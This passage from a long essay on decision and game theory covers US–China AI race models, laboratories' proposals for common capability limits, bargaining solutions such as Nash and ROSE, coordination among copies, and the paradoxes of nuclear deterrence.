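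Katzke and Futerman rely on verification. They doubt that a country could hide such a project, given its need for energy, chips, buildings and researchers, and they expect it to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly holds that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Martin and Kelly (November 2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In a sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they maintain that limits on AI development can be verified and independently audited.

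One side may also benefit from restraint even if the other does not hold back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could protect itself from a preventive attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries. If that is right, pausing alone is less of a disadvantage than the August 2026 model assumes.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, uses less hopeful payoffs. He first models the competition between the United States and China as a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperation brings the highest economic growth but the equilibrium is for each side to sabotage the other. Root disagrees with Katzke and Futerman mostly about the payoffs, particularly how bad it is to win. Evidence about the risk of losing control could settle much of this disagreement.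 Decision theory would still matter if that risk turned out to be low but not negligible, because causal reasoners would then race, while sufficiently similar players who take their similarity into account would not.

### The laboratories' proposals for common limits

By late 2026 the leading laboratories were asking for limits on one another. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In November he proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI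 models*, 2026). A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

A common limit addresses the trust problem in a Stag Hunt by giving every laboratory the same stopping point and a number for judging the others. Like the similarity score of Oesterheld and colleagues, this number is useful only if it changes when behaviour does. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect a perplexity limit to help somewhat, but less than other measures. They point out that a laboratory could game it, because one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Pachocki had himself acknowledged that perplexity is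 hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't account for progress made after the first stage of training.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to OpenAI's figures by publishing his own company's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offered to work on shared measures but listed three drawbacks of using this measure as a limit. Such exchanges let rivals learn more about each other, but each company is still reporting on itself, much as a player might hand over source code when nobody can check that it matches the program being run.

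Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, tries to close that gap with outside evaluators who have the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, before asking democratic governments and companies to coordinate and then seeking terms with authoritarian states. His argument for going first is causal and does not depend on rivals reasoning as he does. He expects them to follow because of what they stand to lose in the market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice had attracted them, after which those companies take more interest in the practice.

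The same essay also shows the limits of this approach. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Admitting evaluators puts a company at some disadvantage, but the company can stay in the race. A laboratory that stopped building while its rivals continued would get the payoff S. Before stopping, it would need either a binding agreement or much better evidence that its rivals would stop too.

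## Bargaining, and games in which the players must act differently

Rivals who pause an arms race together make the same choice, so being very similar can only help them. In other games, the players gain only if they make different choices, so being certain to choose alike hurts them. In bargaining games, the players want a deal but prefer different ones, and being similar gives them little help in choosing one.

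### One winner among twenty

Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma is an extreme case. A trillionaire writes to twenty people and offers a billion dollars to whoever sends him a telegram by noon the next day, but only if exactly one of them does. The players may not consult one another.

If all twenty reason alike and reach a definite answer, either all of them send a telegram or none of them does, and they lose both ways, so they have to randomise. Suppose each sends a telegram with probability p. The chance that exactly one person does so is 20p(1 − p)^19, which is highest when p is 1/20, at (19/20)^19, or about 38 per cent. With that p, there is a 36 per cent chance that nobody sends a telegram and a 26 per cent chance that several people do. Each player's expected winnings are about $19 million.

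A causal reasoner would not keep to this plan. If she expects the other nineteen to follow it, sending a telegram gives her a 38 per cent chance of a billion dollars, and not sending one gives her no chance. The trillionaire pays for the telegram, so sending one never leaves her worse off. Twenty causal reasoners therefore all send telegrams and get nothing. A player who takes into account that the others reason as she does rolls a twenty-sided die and follows the result. She may be tempted to send a telegram whatever the die shows, but if she does, she should expect the others to do the same.

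Hofstadter tried a similar game on the readers of *Scientific American* in 1983. The magazine offered a prize of a million dollars divided by the total number of entries, and readers could enter as many times as they liked by writing the number on a postcard. By the magazine's reasoning, each reader should have rolled a die with as many sides as there were likely entrants and entered once if it came up 1. Many readers instead wrote astronomically large numbers, which reduced the prize to a tiny fraction of a cent. A reader who takes the other entries as fixed does best by writing a number equal to their total, so readers who all reason this way push one another's numbers up without limit.

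### Chicken between copies

Copies do better in Chicken, at least with the following payoffs.

| Chicken | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose two copies have nothing to tell them apart, and each goes straight with probability s. Each is as likely to win 1 as to lose 1, so only crashes affect the expected payoff, which is −10s². This is highest when s is 0, so both copies swerve and get 0. Orthodox players who cannot decide who should yield are usually assigned the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each goes straight one time in ten. Swerving and going straight then both have an expected payoff of −0.1, so neither player can gain by changing, and they crash in one game in a hundred.

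Mutual swerving is still not a Nash equilibrium, since either driver could win 1 by going straight alone. If the drivers are merely similar, then by the break-even formula from earlier, swerving has the higher expected payoff when the probability that they act alike is above 1/6. This threshold is low because a crash is so much worse than yielding. A driver who swerves may still lose 1 to one who does not, so each may want to commit to going straight before the other does.

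How well the copies do depends on the payoffs. If going straight alone were worth 3 instead of 1, the drivers would do best if one went straight and the other swerved, for an average payoff of 1. Copies without labels can't arrange this. Their best option is for each to go straight with probability 1/12, for an average payoff of about 0.08.

An even simpler game shows the problem. Two copies each call heads or tails, and both win if their calls match. They win every time. If they instead win only when their calls differ, the best they can do is toss coins, which wins half the time, and if their coins are copies too, they always lose. Yet swapping the names "heads" and "tails" for one player turns one game into the other. Ordinary game theory treats such a change of names as irrelevant. It matters to copies because they tend to pick the same name, whatever that name stands for.

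Copies can act differently only if something differs between them. Exact copies in identical surroundings can't create a difference by talking, since each will hear exactly what it has just said, but they can create one by tossing independent coins. If each tosses a coin ten times and reads the results as a binary number, the one with the higher number can go first, and they will tie on average only once in 1,024 attempts. A traffic light serves the same purpose for drivers, and neither driver has a reason to disobey it if the other obeys.

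### Copies with numbers

In 2010 Wei Dai used a game of this kind to show a fault in his first version of updateless decision theory. A powerful being copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating. If their choices differ, each gets $10, and otherwise both get nothing.

Dai's original agent could not use the numbers to coordinate with its copy, although they should make this easy. When it sees "1", it must work out what the copy that sees "2" would return if it returned A itself. If its returning A implies that the other copy returns A, then by symmetry its returning B implies that the other returns B, and the copies get nothing either way. If its returning A implies that the other copy returns B, then A and B are equally good, and the agent might as well return A. But the copy that sees "2" reasons the same way,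 so it also returns A.

Dai's revised agent puts the number aside and first compares whole policies.

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A if 1, B if 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B if 1, A if 2 | B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best, but the copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way. Each copy then looks up its own number in the chosen policy and takes the action listed there. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* compares the original agent to a player who acts as if independent of everyone else, and describes the revised agent as coordinating with its alternate selves.

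Numbering the players would also solve the Platonia dilemma. If the trillionaire numbers them at random and they all follow the policy "send a telegram only if you are number 1", one of them always wins the billion. Before the numbers are known, this policy is worth an expected $50 million to each player. But the players have to choose it without updating on their own numbers, because it gives player 7, for example, nothing. If every player instead chose the policy that was best for someone with her number, all twenty would send telegrams. Refusing to update made no difference in the case of twins who observe nothing, because they had nothing to update on.

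The tie between the two good policies is harmless only because the copies share a program. Suppose two strangers play with a spade and a club as their labels. Both decide that whoever has the first label should take the first option. The spade holder thinks of bridge, where spades rank highest, and takes A. The club holder thinks of the alphabet, where clubs come before spades, and also takes A. They get nothing, although they reasoned in much the same way. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) describe the general problem in their work on focal points, which are solutions that stand out to everyone. Labels let players act differently by breaking the symmetry between them, but the more symmetries the labels break, the more solutions could stand out.

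Dai concluded that if the correlation between copies is not always enough to give a good result even when they want the same thing, correlation might never produce a fair result among agents with different programs and aims. He suggested that theorists might instead have to start by specifying a fair way to merge preferences, then ask how to get agents to accept it.

### What happens if talks fail

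Economists have several such specifications for bargaining problems, in which more than one outcome is efficient and the players disagree about which is best. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Chicken is a simple bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that AI systems acting for different people may fail to coordinate on any efficient outcome in such problems.

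The best-known specification is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It requires the set of payoffs the players could reach together and the disagreement point, which is what each would get if talks failed. A player's gain from an outcome is its payoff minus its disagreement payoff, and the solution is the outcome with the largest product of gains. Nash's rule is the only one that never passes up a way to make one player better off without making another worse off, treats players in interchangeable positions alike, does not depend on the units in which we measure each player's utility, and gives the same answer if we remove outcomes it would not have selected.

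Suppose Ann and Bob can split $10, and each cares only about the money. The Nash bargaining solution is the split that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. If neither gets anything without a deal, this product is x(10 − x), where x is Ann's share, and it is largest when each gets $5. If Ann has another offer worth $4, the product is (x − 4)(10 − x), and she gets $7. She also gets $7 if she has no other offer but can make Bob lose $4 if the talks fail. A player's share therefore increases in the same way whether the player has a good alternative or can hurt the other player.

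### One set of weights for everyone

Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* applies this theory to agents who cannot communicate. These agents reason similarly but have different aims and live in distant parts of the universe. Each might do something to further the others' aims, expecting the others to do the same.

In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's aims is worth 1 to her. Spending on Bob's aims has diminishing returns: r units spent in one place are worth √(2r) to him. If each spends everything on their own aims, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Both could do better by spending some units on each other's aims, because the last units Bob spends on his own aims bring him very little, while the first few that Alice spent on them would bring him a lot.

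Suppose Alice and Bob each decide how much to spend on Bob's aims by maximising Alice's payoff plus w times Bob's. The best amount is then w²/2. If Alice uses w = 1 and Bob uses w = 3, she spends 0.5 and he spends 4.5. Bob gets 1 + 3 = 4 and Alice gets 10. If both use w = 2, each spends 2. Bob still gets 4, but Alice gets 11, so using different weights wastes one unit.

Treutlein proves that this holds generally. If the players' contributions add together, and the limits on what each can provide form a smooth curve, the outcome is efficient only if all the cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of utilities. Where the curve has a kink, the outcome may still be efficient if their weights differ slightly.

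The players still have to find the weights. In the example, any common weight between about 1.58 and 2.24 leaves both Alice and Bob at least as well off as they were alone. At the lower end Alice gets 12.5 and Bob gains nothing, and at the upper end Bob gets 4.47 and Alice gains nothing. Being similar does not help them choose within this range, because they may be sure they will use the same weight and still want different ones. Twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma do not have this problem, since they know what to do once they know they will match.

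Alice and Bob can't settle the matter by weighting their utilities equally, because utility has no natural unit. Halving the unit for Bob's payoffs would double all his numbers, and equal weighting could then lead to a different choice. Choosing the weights updatelessly, before learning who is Alice and who is Bob, doesn't help either, because they would still need a common scale to compare one's gains with the other's.

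In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argued that everyone should use impartial weights that give all cooperators the same gains from compromise. One way he suggested to put the utilities on a common scale was to adjust for their variance, or how widely each player's payoffs vary across outcomes. Treutlein objects that this can leave a cooperator worse off than if it had not joined. In his counterexample, player 1 can give up 1 so that player 2 gains 3. Player 2's only alternative to its usual act would hurt them both, so it has nothing to offer in return. The two players' payoffs have equal variance, so the sum of their normalised utilities is highest when player 1 makes the sacrifice, which leaves player 1 with −1 instead of 0.

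Treutlein therefore prefers to choose an outcome directly and work out the weights from it. He favours the Nash bargaining solution, which in the example gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.84 and corresponds to a weight of about 1.92. It is simple, it follows from plausible conditions, and economists have already found it, so other reasoners like us may well find it too, though he acknowledges that this is an informal judgement about psychology. A well-known rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, makes each player's gain proportional to the largest gain that player could have had. Treutlein's version of it gives Alice 10.96 and Bob 4.02.

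If Alice followed Nash and Bob followed the rival rule, little would be wasted, because the two weights are close and each player can contribute without the other's consent. Other problems are more serious. It is unclear what the disagreement point should be for agents who never negotiate, since they have no talks that could fail. Treutlein considers using what they would do if they ignored one another, or what they would threaten to do to get better terms, but leaves the question open. With three or more players, some may also do better by forming a smaller group with its own compromise. If the players left out respond by looking after themselves, there may be no compromise that is safe from such a split.

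### Turning down an unfair offer

A small disagreement about fairness does much more damage when both players have to accept the same terms. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10. If the other accepts, they divide it that way; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who looks only at the effects of her answer will accept any positive amount, so a proposer who can predict this will offer her almost nothing. A responder who refuses everything below $5 can't be exploited like this, but she gets nothing from a proposer who offers $4 because he sincerely believes it is fair.

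*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes that an agent accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under the fair one. In the paper's example, two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Full cooperation gives them 12 each and full defection gives them 8 each. The first program thinks 12 each is fair, but the second thinks it should have 13 and the first 11. If the first program accepted that split, it would encourage others to adopt ideas of fairness that favor themselves. It can safely agree to 10 for itself and 11 for the second, because the second would have got 12 by accepting the equal split. The second program can agree too, because the first gets less than the 11 that the second considers fair. Both do better than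 the 8 they would get from full defection.

A later version applies the idea to the Ultimatum game by having the responder randomly decide whether to accept an unfair offer. If she thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer wants to keep $6, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he would have done better to offer an even split.

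| Proposer keeps | Responder is offered | Probability of accepting | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 1 | $5 |
| $6 | $4 | just under 5/6 (83%) | just under $3.33 |
| $7 | $3 | just under 5/7 (71%) | just under $2.14 |
| $9 | $1 | just under 5/9 (56%) | just under $0.56 |

The responder should also reduce her probability of accepting a little further as the offer gets worse, so that a very unfair offer lowers the proposer's expected payoff more than a slightly unfair one does. She does not need to know whether the proposer is greedy or sincere, or whether he has committed in advance, because the rule depends only on the offer.

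The rule works only if the proposer can foresee how she will respond. If he can't tell her policy from that of someone who accepts everything, her refusals will not deter him. She also has to stick to the policy that was best beforehand, even after he has offered her $4. At that point she is in the same position as the hitchhiker who has reached the city, and a causal reasoner would take the money.

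The players also still lose money when they sincerely disagree about what is fair. If the proposer thinks he deserves $6, the deal falls through one time in six. He averages about $5 and the responder about $3.33, so together they lose $1.67 on average. The responder would have been better off taking the $4.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each player gets what the other considers fair for it. The proposer would get $5 and the responder $4, wasting only $1. Neither player can gain by exaggerating its own claim, because the claim doesn't affect its own payoff. But for the same reason, a player loses nothing by declaring that the other deserves very little. One commenter imagined "pirates", who maximise their own payoff and break ties by choosing the option that is worse for everyone else. Armstrong's rule gives pirates no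 reason to treat the other player fairly, but Yudkowsky's penalty does, even if it is tiny. The commenter thought that agents who could fully inspect each other's decision procedures might reduce the penalty almost to zero and so come close to Armstrong's result.

### The ROSE value

None of this protects a player from threats that worsen the disagreement point. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by Diffractor, examines the CoCo value, which applies when players can pay each other. Each player names a fallback act in case talks fail. The players then do whatever earns the most in total and share the gain over the fallback equally. Each therefore chooses the fallback that maximises its own payoff minus the other's. If Bob finds a way to do Ann $1,000 of harm at no cost to himself, he can demand $500 for not using it.

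Diffractor traces the problem to the rule's assumption that having more options never makes a player worse off. Chicken is a counterexample. If a driver's car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve. Once the driver installs one, the opponent can ask to go straight some of the time.

One remedy is to allow only fallbacks that each player would want to carry out, given what the other would do. But there are usually many of these, and the players would have to agree on one. A commenter also doubted that the remedy suits updateless agents, who can choose any policy. If going straight whenever talks break down is the policy with the best results overall, such an agent will adopt it and follow through on it.

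Diffractor's own proposal, from September 2022, was the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. For two players who can pay each other, it works as follows.

1. Suppose Ann moves first. She considers each of her acts and assumes that Bob would respond with whatever is best for him. She pays him just enough to choose the response with the highest total payoff instead. She picks the act that leaves her with the most after this payment.
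2. Bob guarantees her that amount if she will join him in the pair of acts with the highest total payoff of all. He keeps the rest.
3. Repeat the calculation with Bob moving first. Each player's ROSE value is the average of its two results.

In the game of Chicken above, whoever moves first goes straight and gets 1, and the other swerves and gets −1. Each driver's ROSE value is therefore 0, which they can achieve by both swerving.

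A different example shows how the rule resists threats. Bob owns a factory next to Ann's house. If he runs it dirty, he earns 10 and she gets 0, and if he runs it clean, he earns 7 and she gets 8. Ann can do nothing except pay him.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| CoCo value if Bob can also do Ann 20 of harm at no cost | −7.5 | 22.5 |
| ROSE value, whether or not Bob can do this harm | 5 | 10 |

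Under the ROSE value, Ann pays Bob 3 to run the factory clean, which gives him as much as he could have earned by acting only in his own interest. His power to harm her doesn't affect this sum. Diffractor proved that when one player acts and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is the only rule that satisfies five conditions. The conditions are that nothing is wasted, each player gets at least what it could secure alone, duplicate options change nothing, extra options never hurt the player who acts, and a costless power to harm has no effect.

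The protection fails against conditional threats, which punish only some of the other player's choices. Suppose Ann acquires a device that wipes out Bob's earnings if he runs the factory dirty. When she moves first, he does best to run it clean and earn 7, so she keeps 8 instead of 5. When he moves first, she still gets 5. Her ROSE value rises from 5 to 6.5, at Bob's expense. A more destructive device would gain her no more than this, so the rule at least removes the incentive to escalate threats. Diffractor later reported finding a variant that withstands conditional threats, but said it needed a lot more work.

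The results can also look unfair. In the factory example, Ann receives the entire gain from the deal. A commenter described a baker who has already baked a loaf and must either sell it to one particular customer or throw it away. The loaf is worth nothing to him now, so under the ROSE value the customer pays him a cent. He can recover the cost of his ingredients only if he and the customer agree on a price before he bakes.

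The method has further difficulties when players can't pay each other. It then converts their utilities into an imaginary currency, with exchange rates that depend on the outcome under consideration. Some bargaining problems have several ROSE outcomes, so the players have to bargain again over which to choose, and Diffractor had not proved that every game has one. But ROSE outcomes, unlike the Nash bargaining solution, always leave both players at least as well off as if they had tossed a coin and let the winner pick any outcome that the loser would not walk away from.

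### When similar reasoners disagree about what is fair

Likeness between players helps somewhat against self-serving ideas of fairness, as an example from *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) illustrates. Two players are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so each gets 1 if both always cooperate. But each thinks it is entitled to cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Following Yudkowsky's principle, each will accept less than 1.1, but only if the other's payoff falls below 0.8 by a tenth as much. The best outcome both will accept is for each to cooperate about 77 per cent of the time, for a payoff of 0.77, which is less than the 0.8 each was prepared to allow the other.

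A player who knows that the other reasons in the same way should expect that if it favors itself, the other will too. Among standards that both might adopt, an unbiased one is best for both, so each has a reason to give up its claim to special treatment. This argument works only if their positions are interchangeable. Suppose Ann did more of the work and Bob has the greater need. "Divide by effort" and "divide by need" are both impartial rules, but Ann would gain from the first and Bob from the second, and both can see this. They can therefore make incompatible demands even if they think in exactly the same way and each would take the other's view in the other's place.

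Yudkowsky's principle is meant to limit the damage from this, but each player has to bring its own idea of a fair outcome, and Yudkowsky admits he assumes these ideas by "magic". It is also unclear how heavily players should penalise departures from their own standard. Heavy penalties discourage opportunists but waste more when the disagreement is sincere, and a sincere player may look like an opportunist. Diffractor suggested that players who disagree about the solution could bargain over that too, and repeat the process until the remaining differences were tiny. But they would then need to agree on what happens if the second round of talks fails.

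Another approach tries to make disagreement less harmful without resolving it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the players' bargaining strategies that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, programs that can read each other might agree to renegotiate whenever their demands are incompatible. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, sufficiently transparent agents can each secure at least the efficient outcome they like least. In the game of Chicken above, this minimum would be −1 instead of −10. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiation cannot guarantee the players more than this minimum, so it does not settle who gets the better deal.

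Players may not adopt even safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might first lock in commitments that rule these improvements out. In an earlier essay, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), he expected intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases but found several popular arguments for this view unconvincing and too confident.

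## Threats, mutual deterrence and the race to commit first

Diffractor designed the ROSE value to make threats useless, but many governments rely on threats for safety. A nuclear-armed country announces that it will retaliate if attacked, hoping that a rival who expects retaliation won't attack. The threat harms nobody if it works, but if the rival attacks anyway, retaliating will kill a great many more people without undoing any of the damage. It therefore seems right to intend to retaliate but wrong to do it, which philosophers call the paradox of deterrence.

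### Intending what it would be wrong to do

The philosopher Gregory Kavka's *Some paradoxes of deterrence* (1978) describes "Special Deterrent Situations", in which an agent correctly believes four things. First, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people to prevent a terrible and unjust offence. Second, this intention would very probably prevent the offence. Third, so much is at stake that a comparison of the expected harms clearly favours having the intention. Fourth, if the offence happened anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka's example is a superpower whose rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies.

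Kavka argues that in such a situation it is right to intend to do something wrong. This contradicts the principle that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong, which he finds at least implicitly in Aquinas, Kant and many others. Most intentions matter only because they lead to the intended act. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it works, the agent never has to act on it.

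Kavka's second paradox is that a fully rational and good agent can't form the intention to retaliate. It knows it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and a rational agent can't intend to do what it sees conclusive reasons against. A vengeful person can still form the intention. Kavka expected few real cases to meet all four conditions, because bluffing usually has a good chance of success. But he noted that writers on nuclear strategy often insist on a real intention to retaliate.

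Philosophers disagreed about how making a threat relates to carrying it out. Anthony Kenny held that forming the intention is wrong. In *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), Dworkin groups Kavka with David Lewis because both treat the threat and its execution as separate questions. Dworkin sides with David Gauthier, who held that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no further justification. Gauthier partly changed his mind in 1994. In *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), MacIntosh defends both forming the intention and acting on it, provided the agent first changes what it wants.

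| | Form the intention? | Retaliate if deterrence fails? |
|---|---|---|
| **Kenny** | No | No |
| **Kavka and Lewis** | Yes | No |
| **Gauthier in 1984** | Yes | Yes |
| **Gauthier in 1994** | Only under a policy that is worth having even after paying for retaliation | Only under such a policy |
| **MacIntosh** | Yes, by coming to want retaliation | Yes |

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, saw no inconsistency in approving of the intention to retaliate while condemning retaliation itself, because forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts. In his view, an officer who stands ready to retaliate is protecting his country as well as he can and is also prepared to commit a massacre, and Lewis felt no need to combine these facts into a single verdict on the man.

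Lewis also thought the paradox had nothing to do with the deterrence the United States actually practised, and called the nuclear version of the case "completely bogus". The paradox doesn't arise if a country can deter its rival in some other way, such as bluffing, making retaliation automatic or leaving the rival unsure what would happen.

### Gauthier's change of mind

Gauthier argued in 1984 that intending to retaliate is rational because it has the best expected results, and that retaliating must therefore be rational too, since nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. MacIntosh reports an objection from Mark Vorobej that reasons in the opposite direction, from the act to the intention. The best disposition is retaliatory before an attack but peaceful after it, so an agent that always adopts the best disposition will drop its intention to retaliate as soon as the attack comes.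 Since the agent can foresee this, it can't sincerely form the intention.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave up his general defence of deterrence after comparing threats with assurances. Suppose Ann helps Bob with his harvest because he has assured her that he will help with hers. Bob has to do some work to keep his word, but he still ends up better off than if he had never given it. Now suppose they share the upkeep of a lane, and Bob threatens to let it fall into disrepair if Ann stops helping. If she stops anyway and he carries out the threat, he ends up worse off than if he had never made it, because he needs the lane himself. Under Gauthier's new test, an agent should keep a commitment only if doing so leaves the agent better off than making no commitment would have.

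By this test, the hitchhiker who has reached the city should pay, because without her promise she would have died in the desert, but a country that has just suffered an attack should not retaliate, because its threat has gained it nothing. Gauthier's position therefore lies between CDT, which recommends neither act, and updateless decision theory, which can recommend both.

The test can leave an agent worse off, as another of Gauthier's examples shows. Bob can get help only by promising unconditionally to return it. The exchange has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to him and is otherwise worth nothing, so it is worth 6.4 on average. Without help he gets 5. But when Bob is unlucky, keeping the promise would leave him with less than 5, so by Gauthier's test he would break it. He therefore can't sincerely make the promise, and he gets only 5. An updateless agent makes the promise, keeps it even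 when unlucky, and averages 6.4.

Gauthier recovers some of this loss by applying the test to policies. A firm may rationally punish a competitor for cutting prices, even at a loss, if its policy of punishing price-cutters has left it better off overall. Suppose a country has twenty potential attackers, each of which would inflict a loss of 10, and a policy of retaliation deters all but one. The country is far better off than if it had lost 200 if retaliating brings its loss from that one attack to 12, but not if retaliating brings the loss to 1,000. Gauthier therefore concludes that a rational agent cannot sincerely make an "apocalyptic threat", one that would bring utter disaster on the agent itself if it failed. This rules out threats of all-out nuclear retaliation, which were the reason for the debate.

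MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that Gauthier's theories fail by their own standard and end up recommending the same acts as the orthodox theory. He proposes instead that the agent revise its aims. An agent that wants only to minimise harm can see that coming to want to punish attackers would serve this aim. Once it has this new desire, retaliating is the best way to get what it wants. Lewis had already considered a similar proposal in a footnote, and replied that acting on an implanted desire satisfies that desire but may not serve the agent's desires as a whole.

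MacIntosh's solution also changes the game, because a player who wants revenge has different payoffs from one who wants only to limit the damage. In the same way, a prisoner who cares about her clone is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The solution may explain why vengeful people can deter others, but it leaves open what an agent with the original aims should do after an attack.

### How often a threat may fail

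Suppose that a country loses 10 if its rival attacks and 12 in total if it then retaliates, and that the rival will attack if it expects no retaliation. After an attack, a causal reasoner compares a loss of 10 with one of 12 and does not retaliate. An evidential reasoner does the same, because it already knows that the attack has happened. A rival that can predict this will therefore attack, and the country will lose 10.

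An updateless agent compares policies from the point of view it had before the attack. Let f be the probability that the rival attacks a country known to retaliate. The agent's expected loss is 10 if it never retaliates and 12f if it always does. Always retaliating is therefore the better policy unless deterrence fails more than 83 per cent of the time. If the rival attacks anyway, the agent retaliates, because its policy requires it.

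If retaliating would bring the loss to 1,000, the policy's expected loss is 1,000f, and it is worthwhile only if deterrence fails less than 1 per cent of the time. Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Rationality and deterrence*, describe a related problem for classical deterrence theory, which holds that peace becomes more stable as war becomes more destructive. They argue that, by the theory's own logic, greater destruction should make the status quo break down. For an updateless agent, greater destruction has both effects, because it gives the rival more reason to hold back, which lowers f, but also lowers the failure rate the agent can tolerate.

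These thresholds assume that an undeterred rival is certain to attack. If it would attack only one time in five, the average loss from not making the threat is just 2, and the thresholds fall to 17 per cent and 0.2 per cent. A government that exaggerates its rival's aggression will therefore overrate the value of threatening it.

To be worth having, a real intention to retaliate must also deter better than a bluff. If g is the probability that the rival attacks a country that is only bluffing, the expected loss from bluffing is 10g. With a total loss of 12 and f at 5 per cent, the real intention is better if g is above 6 per cent. With a total loss of 1,000 and f at 0.5 per cent, g has to be above 50 per cent. When retaliation is catastrophic, a country should therefore prefer bluffing unless its rival is very good at telling a bluff from a real intention.

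A causal reasoner can also benefit from retaliation if it can commit to it in advance. With a total loss of 12 and f at 5 per cent, a machine that retaliates automatically lowers its expected loss from 10 to 0.6, so the machine is worth up to 9.4. Brams and Kilgour think that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment like this ensures that the country will carry out its threats. An updateless agent does not need the machine, but its rival must be able to tell that it will retaliate. If the rival mistakes it for an ordinary causal reasoner, the rival will attack, and the agent will retaliate and lose 12 instead of 10.

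A country that makes a catastrophic threat can reduce its expected loss by making retaliation uncertain. Suppose it retaliates after only 2 per cent of attacks, and retaliating raises its loss from 10 to 1,000. Its average loss after an attack is then 29.8, so the policy is worthwhile as long as deterrence fails less than 34 per cent of the time. A 2 per cent chance of retaliation may be enough to deter a rival that would gain 10 from an unpunished attack and lose 1,000 from a punished one, since it would lose about 10 on average by attacking. But a causal reasoner would not deliberately take even that chance of retaliating after an attack. The risk has to come from something outside its control, such as a panicking commander. Zagare and Kilgour examine threats that "leave something to chance" as one of three proposed solutions to the paradox.

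### Two similar powers that can destroy each other

When both sides have nuclear weapons, each also has to decide whether to strike first. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models this decision separately from the decision to build the weapons. It assumes that each side can still retaliate after an attack, but that striking first weakens the retaliation by destroying some of the other side's weapons.

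| Second strike | Refrain | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **Strike** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

This is a Stag Hunt. Each side does best to refrain if the other refrains, but would rather strike if the other is certain to strike. A causal reasoner should refrain if it thinks the probability that the other side will refrain is above one third. A player who takes likeness into account should refrain if the probability that both sides choose the same action is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Exact copies compare 0 for both refraining with −4 for both striking, so they refrain. The likeness does not need to be strong, because even a rival that tosses a coin will match a player's choice 50 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold.

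The payoff of −2 for a lone striker already includes the other side's retaliation. Suppose instead that neither side would ever retaliate, and that a lone striker would gain 3 while its victim would still lose 5. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which causal reasoners strike and players who take likeness into account need a match probability above 67 per cent to hold back. The threat of retaliation therefore gives causal reasoners a reason to keep the peace, and lowers the match probability that the other players need to 43 per cent.

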